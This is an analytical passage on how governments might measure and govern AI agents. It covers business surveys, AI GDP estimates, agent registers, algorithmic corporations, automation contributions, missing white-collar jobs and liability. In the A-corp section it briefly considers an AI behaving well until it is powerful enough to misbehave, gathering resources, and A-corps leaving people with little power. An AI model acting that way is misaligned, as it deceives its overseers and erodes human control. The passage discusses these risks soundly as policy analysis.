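| Ramp, January 2026 | Payment for an AI product | 46.6% |
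| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive's report that the firm actively uses AI | 69% |

The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the executives' higher figure to weighting. When firms are weighted by employment, a bank with 20,000 employees counts 10,000 times as much as a hairdresser with two, instead of the same. Weighting this way raises the Census Bureau's figure for last winter from 18 to 32 per cent. An office that published a single figure for firms with agents would also have to choose whether to weight by employment, and the weighted figure would probably be closer to what most users wanted.

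The Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and includes "virtual SI agents for customer service" among the new examples. The share of firms answering "yes" went from 24.6 per cent before the change to 24.2 and then 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have had little effect on that share. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of uncertain answers rose to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise.

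A question about agents would need even more care, because insurers and estate agencies employ human agents. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, avoids this problem in a draft question for workers. One of the options is an AI system that can "attempt to carry out multi-step computer projects independently", with examples such as Claude Code. Firms could probably understand a similar description.

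The think tank's question is meant for the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 American households a month. Workers can describe how they use AI, and the draft also asks how many more hours they would need without it. But they may know nothing about an agent that reconciles their employer's invoices overnight. In another survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start asking people in January 2027 how much time they spend using AI, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). This could also miss work done by agents, because somebody who gives an agent two minutes of instructions and leaves it to work for six hours might report two minutes.

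For firms, the Census Bureau wants to repeat its detailed AI questions and move three of them into the regular survey. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) lists their subjects as generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees. This would give regular figures on AI's effect on staff numbers, but none of the three subjects is specific to agents.

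### What AI companies can see

AI companies have records of use, so they don't have to rely on what customers remember. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with its Claude models. Software matches each conversation to a task from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and sorts them by whether the user handed over the whole task or worked through it with the model. If someone at the furniture retailer asked Claude to answer a complaint about a damaged sofa, the software might file the conversation under a task listed for customer service representatives.

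Researchers have similar data for OpenAI's ChatGPT. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses records from inside organisations to examine who uses ChatGPT, how intensively and for which tasks, comparing staff by job function, by seniority, and by whether they are managers. A business survey could hardly collect this much detail, because the person who fills in the form doesn't know how everyone else in the firm uses ChatGPT.

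However, the results often come as shares of use, which can be misleading when the total is growing. Suppose programming falls from 40 to 30 per cent of a provider's conversations in a year while the total number of conversations doubles. The number of programming conversations has risen by half, although a chart of shares would show a decline.

Agents also make it harder to tell what one recorded use of a model represents. An insurer's agent might call its model 30 times to settle one claim, as it reads a policy, looks at photographs, checks a price list and writes to the customer. A provider that classified each call separately would record 30 small tasks from several occupations. If the insurer sent the photographs to another company's model, neither provider would see the whole claim. Providers also usually can't tell whether the insurer accepted the agent's decision, or how many claims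 handlers it employed before and after it started using the agent.

Each AI provider sees only its own customers, and providers define tasks and users differently. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that researchers and officials often can't get the data at all. It suggests that the Department of Labor could arrange access and set common standards. Even then, providers could mostly report which tasks people give to AI and how often, and a statistical office would still need to ask firms about the results.

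### A $250bn "AI GDP"

Economists can also estimate the size of the AI economy from what companies spend on computing, without requiring deployers to fill in a form. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats American AI as a single industry and estimates that its output, or "AI GDP", was about $250bn in 2025. The estimate includes both the computing that runs models for users and the computing used for research and training.

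The $250bn is nominal, meaning that it is in the prices of the time. To find out how much more AI the money bought each year, Korinek and McKelvey also adjust for quality. In 2024 and 2025 spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year, which multiplied it by about 2.4. The amount of computing grew by more than 200 per cent, or a factor of 3, because chips improved and each dollar bought about 1.25 times as much. Better algorithms then got more out of the same computing. With these adjustments, AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year, or a factor of about 21:

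growth in output = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in output per unit of computing

21 ≈ 2.4 × 1.25 × 7

The last factor, which these figures imply, is by far the largest and the hardest to measure. The economists base the quality adjustment partly on the prices AI companies charge software developers for a fixed level of performance.

*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of this work, argues that growth of 2,000 per cent or more indicates productive capacity and should not be read as ordinary growth in GDP or welfare. It also recommends publishing ranges that show how sensitive the results are to their assumptions. The first point is particularly relevant to agents. Suppose the furniture retailer spends $10,000 on its support agent in both years, while the price of a given level of performance falls by 90 per cent. The adjusted figure would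 count ten times as much AI in the second year, whether the agent now settled disputes about damaged sofas instead of referring them to staff, or used a much better model to answer the same 90,000 questions about delivery dates.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) describes the $250bn as part of ordinary GDP, since people buy and sell the computing at market prices. The estimate therefore regroups activity already in the official total and should not be added to it. It is useful for following the whole industry, but it includes chatbots and the training of new models as well as agents, and it does not show whether the agents' users are insurers or retailers.

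A question about AI spending in an ordinary business survey would fill part of that gap. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks the Census Bureau to add an item for AI expenditure to its main annual survey of firms. The Bureau was planning instead to remove some details about software investment to save firms time. Many firms would struggle to separate AI from other software on a single invoice, but an insurer that pays $1m a year for an AI claims agent could easily report the sum.

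### Asking firms to blame a layoff on AI

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require reports about jobs instead of agents. Large companies and federal agencies would tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. They would also report any unfilled posts, hiring or retraining that resulted from AI.

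Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), current to 3 August, did not list it among enacted laws. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Firms would have to decide what caused each layoff, which is often unclear. An insurer might cut 30 claims handlers in a year when it introduced an agent, merged two offices and lost a large customer. It could justify attributing almost any number of those cuts to the agent, from zero to 30. Managers who wanted to impress investors might credit AI with more of the cuts, while those worried about bad publicity might credit it with none. Firms face the same difficulty with the question about automation that New York decided to add to its layoff notices. Firms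 also file these notices only when they dismiss people, so the notices miss any firm that uses an agent and stops hiring instead.

Officials could instead collect facts that firms don't have to interpret. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding occupation and hours to the quarterly wage reports that American employers already file. Officials could then see, for example, that an insurer had 100 claims handlers in March and 70 in December. The reports would not show whether the insurer used an AI agent, so somebody would still have to ask the firm.

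### Five questions for firms already on the list

The main rival to an agent register would be a short set of questions for firms that are already on the business register, under the numbers they already have. A form might ask a firm:

- whether it uses AI that carries out multi-step work with little human direction;
- which functions use it, from a fixed list;
- how much it spent on it in the last year;
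- how many tasks the largest deployment finished, and how many went back to staff;
- whether staff hours in those functions rose or fell, and by roughly how much.

Firms' answers would be valuable if they were linked to the firm's existing employer number, because a statistical office could then match them to its wages, staff and sales. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, single-location firms already check the employer number from their latest payroll tax return.

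Suppose insurers that introduced claims agents went from an average of 100 claims handlers to 80, while similar insurers without agents went from 100 to 95. The difference of 15 jobs per insurer would be a reasonable first estimate of the agents' effect, but not proof, since the first group may have been restructuring anyway. A register of individual agents would not solve this problem, because it can't show what a firm would have done without its agent.

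The table compares this approach with the other sources, none of which was designed to measure agents.

| Source | Firms with agents | Jobs given to agents | Amount of work | Cost | Output and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current business surveys | AI in general | AI in general, by function | Very rough | No | Direction of change in staff |
| Providers' usage data | Own customers, at best | Detailed, but not always whole jobs | Volume of use | Own sales | No |
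| AI GDP | No | No | National total for all AI, adjusted for quality | National total for all AI | No |
| Layoff reports | No | No | No | No | Changes that large firms attribute to AI |
| New questions for firms | Yes | Yes, by function | Rough, mainly for the largest deployment | Yes | Yes, when combined with tax and wage records |

Adding survey questions takes time for both the U.S. Census Bureau and the businesses that answer them. Before the last set of AI questions, the Bureau held two rounds of tests to see how people understood the drafts, according to its *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025). It estimated that each reply would take 20 minutes, so 117,000 replies would take American businesses about 39,000 hours. If checking the quality of one agent's work took 100 hours a year, the same amount of time would cover only 390 agents.

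A sample survey could also be much smaller than a register. If 5 per cent of firms used agents and 10,000 randomly chosen firms replied, the margin of error for that share would be about 0.4 percentage points. Total spending on agents would be harder to estimate because a few large firms might account for most of it. Statistical offices usually handle this by surveying all the largest firms and a sample of the rest.

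Survey questions would miss some of the same agents as a register, for instance when a firm doesn't know that its software contains one. If answering were voluntary, a statistical office could get replies from only one firm in ten, so it would be better to make answers compulsory, at least for large firms.

Countries would also have to agree on the wording of the questions, or they would repeat the confusion between the American and European figures. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that no comparable global data yet exist on the tasks firms delegate to AI. Thirty countries would probably find it easier to adopt the same five questions than to build compatible registers of agents.

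### What records of individual agents would add

A survey that counts deployments on one day each year could not show how quickly firms replace them. An insurer with three deployments this January and three next January might have kept all of them or replaced all three.

Asking firms how long their current deployments have been running would undercount short-lived ones. Suppose a firm has one agent that runs all year and another that it replaces every week. On any given day, one of its two agents is short-lived, but over the year, 52 of its 53 agents are. A register that recorded every start and end date would show this, provided that firms reported when deployments ended.

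Firms could supply some of this information without listing their agents. In the American survey of job turnover, employers report their total hires and departures but don't name the workers. They could similarly report how many deployments they started and closed in a year:

deployments at the end = deployments at the start + started − closed

If a country had a steady 200,000 deployments and firms closed 100,000 a year, the average deployment would last about two years. This calculation would not work while adoption was growing quickly, because most deployments would be too new to have closed. The average would also not show how much lifetimes varied, for example between a claims assistant that ran for five years and a pilot that a firm abandoned within a month.

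Individual records would be better than company totals for linking an agent to its tasks. If an insurer reports that it spent $2m on three deployments, one of them a claims assistant, and needed 20 per cent fewer staff hours, a statistician can't tell how much of the saving came from the assistant. With a separate entry for each deployment, the statistician could see whether the assistant settled more claims after a change of model, and could compare claims assistants across 500 insurers.

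A statistical office could survey a sample of deployers instead of registering every agent in the country. It could choose 2,000 deployers from the business register, ask them for separate figures on each deployment, and return to the same firms every quarter. This would provide data on agents' lifespans, histories and links to tasks with a small fraction of the paperwork, although the sample might miss rare uses of agents.

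Officials would need a complete list if they had to find particular agents. If a model began to misjudge water damage, for example, a sample could show that roughly 12 per cent of insurers used it, but an authority would need the names of all those insurers to warn them.

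## What would registration imply for legal status, tax and jobs?

An authority with a complete list of agents could warn every insurer that used a faulty model, tax those insurers, or help an injured customer sue one of them. Each use would need its own law in addition to registration. The uses can also conflict, since firms have less reason to report honestly when the list determines their taxes.

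### What an identifier changes in law

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Reznikova and colleagues do not intend DEAI to give agents legal personality. Their comparison with vehicles fits, because a number plate does not let a van sign a lease or pay a fine. Likewise, an identifier would not let an insurer's claims agent own money. If the agent ordered a repair, the garage would bill the insurer.

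Their comparison with companies is less reassuring, because in most countries a company does not exist until it is registered, and from then on it is a legal person. They say that registration merely records that a company exists and what it does. The law that set up DEAI would have to make clear that an entry did not create a legal person.

A register can also acquire legal functions. Ship registers record mortgages, and in English and American law a creditor can bring a claim against the ship itself, although a ship cannot own anything. A parliament could likewise allow every registered agent to hold up to $10,000 in its own bank account. The law would create that right, but the register would make it much easier to apply, because banks could look up an agent's number. Reznikova and colleagues argue that the law recognised companies as persons because of their role in the economy, and that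 agents may eventually need new institutions too, though perhaps without full personality.

Press reports about Estonia went well beyond what the law provided. Ilves quotes Bloomberg's headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former minister's remark about the first official non-human member of society. The economy minister has since said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own. Ilves, expressing a personal view rather than government policy, writes that Estonia is not "(now)" aiming to grant agents rights or personhood. A later parliament could decide otherwise.

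### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want to create a legal person, but it would be a company rather than the agent itself. Agents would sign their actions through this AI-run "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

People would own every A-corp and would have to disclose their ownership, whereas many American states let the owners of a limited liability company stay anonymous. An owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. A national registry would hold the matching public keys and could list what each agent was allowed to do. A garage could then check within a fraction of a second whether an insurer's agent had authority to order a $3,000 repair.

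Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to ask for its credentials. Some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not check whom they are dealing with. The law would therefore require agents to act through an A-corp whenever they did anything economically significant. Businesses would have to check that agents complied, and those that didn't check might share liability for any harm. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, so the legal change may be smaller than it sounds.

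Giving the A-corp its own property affects who pays for damage. Suppose an insurer puts $50,000 into an A-corp that handles claims, and the A-corp causes $400,000 of losses. With ordinary limited liability, the victims could collect $50,000 and would have to persuade a court to make the insurer pay the rest. If the insurer had registered its agent without forming an A-corp, the victims could claim the full amount from the insurer, provided it was liable. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They add that courts can already hold owners liable if they put too little money into a company or order it to do wrong. They would accept stricter rules if these powers proved too weak.

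Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that fines and confiscation work only on beings with fears and desires. They reply that an agent only has to behave as though it pursues goals, because it will then avoid losing the money and computing power it needs. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has yet governed AI agents this way.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, that a legal route to wealth makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. These replies work best for an AI that is still weaker than the courts. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps could not solve the problem alone.

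The last objection is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. But voters could do this only if they kept their influence as wealth moved to A-corps, and the objection is that they might not.

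| | Agent registered under DEAI | Agents acting through an A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money the agent spends? | The deployer | The A-corp |
| Who is bound by its contracts? | The deployer | The A-corp |
| Whom can a victim sue? | The deployer, and perhaps the model's provider | The A-corp, and in some cases its owners |
| What would a count of entries measure? | Agents above the threshold | Companies, each with any number of agents |

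Statisticians could add A-corps to the business register the same way they add other companies. If an insurance group with three companies set up an A-corp, the group would have four companies, but a statistical office would probably still treat it as one enterprise.

### A contribution for each cFTE

Many state pensions depend on contributions from wages, so their income falls when firms replace employees with software. Reznikova and colleagues propose that each cFTE that replaces human labour should generate a payment to pension and social funds comparable to a worker's:

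contribution = cFTE that replaces workers × average wage × contribution rate

At a wage of $50,000 and a rate of 20 per cent, each cFTE would cost a firm $10,000 a year. The furniture retailer with an agent of 15 cFTE would owe up to $150,000.

The proposal has no rule for deciding which cFTE replaces workers. If the retailer's agent also wrote 10 cFTE of call summaries, for example, that work would replace nobody. Charging for the summaries would add $100,000 to the bill, and the retailer would presumably stop having them written.

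Social funds could lose substantial contributions. In the earlier example of the firm that replaced 20 people with an agent service, the funds lose $300,000 a year at a contribution rate of 20 per cent. The firm's profit rises by $500,000, so a corporate tax of 25 per cent recovers only $125,000. The provider may also pay tax on its new sales, and the 20 people may find other jobs and contribute again, but neither is guaranteed.

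Contributions can also push firms towards automation that would otherwise be unprofitable. An employee on $50,000 costs the retailer $60,000 with contributions. If an agent does the same work for $55,000, the retailer will choose the agent, even though the employee would be cheaper without contributions. Charging contributions equally on both would remove this bias.

The main argument against a tax on automation is that it would discourage firms from using cheaper production methods. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments should tax consumption or incomes and leave the goods firms use in production untaxed. One condition is that the government can set its other taxes freely. In practice, it may have no other way to compensate people who lose their jobs, so there is some case for taxing automation, at least for a time.

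Even so, a government could achieve the same aims more simply by reducing contributions on wages and replacing the money with a higher tax on profits or consumption. That would also make employees cheaper relative to agents, without anyone having to measure cFTE. A charge on cFTE would be unstable, because the retailer's bill would fall from $150,000 to $90,000 if it compared the agent with AI-assisted workers and reported 9 cFTE instead of 15. The retailer could also avoid the charge by hiring a foreign call centre that uses agents.

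Arbel and colleagues would tax the assets of A-corps. They suggest that this might distort behaviour less than taxes on people, because AIs may have no leisure to choose over work. But the people who own the A-corps could respond to the tax by investing less.

Two other proposals aim to keep people in work, and neither depends on a register of agents. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US, a non-profit that helps American workers adapt to AI, is exploring changes to corporate taxes for this purpose. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

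### Why statisticians cannot share returns with the tax office

The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics require the data that statistical offices collect on individual people and firms to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". If DEAI's reports were statistical returns, a government that followed the principle could not use them to charge contributions.

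Tax authorities can give data to statistical offices. In the United States, the tax service gives the Census Bureau information from firms' tax returns, which the Bureau uses to maintain its business register. By law, the Bureau may use firms' survey answers only for statistics, so it cannot tell the tax service that a firm reported higher sales in a survey than on its tax return. European Union law similarly gives statistical offices access to administrative records but restricts the use of confidential data collected for statistics.

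A government could therefore have the tax authority run the register and send copies to the statistical office. This would respect the principle, but the figures would probably be too low, because the retailer would save $10,000 a year for every cFTE it left out. Firms have similar reasons to understate their wage bills, but employees can compare their payslips with what the employer reported for them. An agent has no payslip, and probably only the retailer would know how many of the agent's answers were right.

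The alternative is to collect cFTE for statistics only and base any tax on something others can check, such as payments to AI providers. Statisticians could still help the tax authority without naming any firm. If firms declared 100,000 cFTE for tax and a confidential sample survey suggested the true total was 150,000, the authority would know that a third was missing, but not which firms had underreported.

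Governments should decide whether registration data can be used for tax before they collect the first returns. If firms reported their agents under a promise of confidentiality and a later law taxed them on those figures, the firms might also become less honest in surveys about wages and sales.

### Why 15 cFTE is not 15 lost jobs

Suppose the furniture retailer had 20 support staff before it introduced its agent. The agent now settles 90,000 of the 120,000 tickets a year, which counts as 15 cFTE. Handling the other 30,000 takes five people, and checking the agent's work takes almost three more. The retailer now needs eight support staff, so 12 posts disappear. It moves four of the 12 people to the sales team, dismisses three, and does not replace the five who leave for other jobs.

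| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Agent's work, in cFTE | 15 |
| Fall in support staff | 12 |
| Fall in the retailer's total staff | 8 |
| Dismissals | 3 |

Any of these numbers could be described as the labour the agent replaced. At $10,000 each, the retailer would contribute between $30,000 and $150,000.

The difference is larger in a growing firm. If the retailer's tickets doubled to 240,000, the agent would do 30 cFTE and the retailer would need about 16 support staff, only four fewer than before. Without the agent, it would have needed 40. Most of the effect would be on 20 unidentifiable people whom the retailer would otherwise have hired.

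Surveys of workers cannot identify the people the retailer never hired. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6 per cent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 per cent believed AI had helped them get promoted. Someone the retailer never hired had no job there to lose, so they would answer "no" when asked whether they had lost one to AI.

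What happens outside the firm also matters, but a register entry for the retailer's agent would not record it. The people who left may work elsewhere, and a rival without an agent may lose customers and cut staff. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could move into growing occupations with little or no retraining.

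### The 1.5 million missing jobs

America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to an estimate published in November 2026 by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring workers, rather than from layoffs.

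The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth assumed for white-collar employment. If employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than its earlier trend, the expected total after seven years would be about 1.1 million lower, and most of the gap would disappear. Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, gets a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the trend of 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information and business services grew by 1.9 per cent a year. The two estimates also seem to cover slightly different industries, since 3 million jobs are about 8 per cent of Levanon's trend, which implies actual employment of around 34.5 million.

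Another count shows a gain rather than a loss. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* cites figures from The Economist showing that America has added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs since late 2022. Both counts could be right, because this one includes management and professional jobs, many of which are in hospitals, factories and other places outside the office industries.

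Even if everyone agreed on the gap, they would still have to explain it. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors kept increasing their output after their employment peaked in November 2022. This would happen if agents were replacing staff, but also if firms had hired too many people and then found they could manage without some of them.

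Entry-level job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, their share of all postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. Comparing industries rules out causes that affect all of them equally. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may have been strongest in the industries that use AI widely, such as software.

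*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people used Claude for their tasks. It found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations with the most use, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023. If these findings are right, social funds could lose income even where agents had replaced nobody, and a charge for replacing workers would not recover the loss.

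Claims in the public debate are often stronger than this evidence supports. Martin (2026) presents the November report under the headline *AI is making it hard for young people to find work*, which attributes the difficulty to AI without qualification. The Burning Glass Institute encouraged this reading with its own subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

A register of agents would not have settled the matter, even if it had shown that agents in these industries did exactly 1.5 million cFTE of work, matching the gap in jobs. Some of that work would have been new, like the retailer's call summaries, and some would have helped firms to grow and hire. Interest rates might have accounted for most of the missing jobs, making the match a coincidence, though many people would have concluded that agents explained the whole gap. The register could still have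 helped economists see whether hiring fell more in firms with agents than in similar firms without them.

### Who is liable, and who can see the entries?

A register could identify who deployed an agent, but the person harmed often knows that already. If an insurer's agent wrongly cancels a home policy and the house burns down, the customer knows which insurer to sue. A court would still have to decide whether the insurer had been careless, whether the model's provider shared the blame and how much the customer had lost. A register entry with a start date and a figure of 40 cFTE would not help answer these questions.

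A register would be more useful to the owner of a small online shop that crashed because an unknown agent sent it millions of requests. But the owner could find the right entry only if the requests carried the agent's identifier, which DEAI does not specify. A-corps would go further by letting investigators trace each signed action through the chain of permissions to the company and its owners. An employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not use that defence for one of its agents. A court would still have to decide whether the action was unlawful.

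Public access would help victims but could expose firms and individuals. The entry for a freelance translator's agent might show how much of the work the translator does personally, and an insurer's entry might show its rivals how many claims handlers it has replaced. Under Arbel and colleagues' scheme, a business that dealt with an A-corp would not normally learn its owner's name, much as a shop can accept a card payment while the bank keeps the customer's details. This is hard to reconcile with the scheme's requirement that owners record changes of ownership publicly, because the business could look up the owner if anyone could search those records.

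Statistical confidentiality would protect the entries much better, but it would also stop the statistical office from naming insurers that used a faulty model, even to a regulator that wanted to warn them. Under separate laws, a government could publish a list of each deployer's name, a contact and the agent's function, while the statistical office collected data on output, spending and staff hours in confidence.

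The totals the office published could also reveal figures for individual firms. If only two insurers in a region used claims agents and the office reported 52 cFTE between them, the one with 40 would know that its rival had 12. Statistical offices already withhold or combine figures in such cases. They would probably have to do so often in the early years of a register, when many regions and industries would have only a few large agents.
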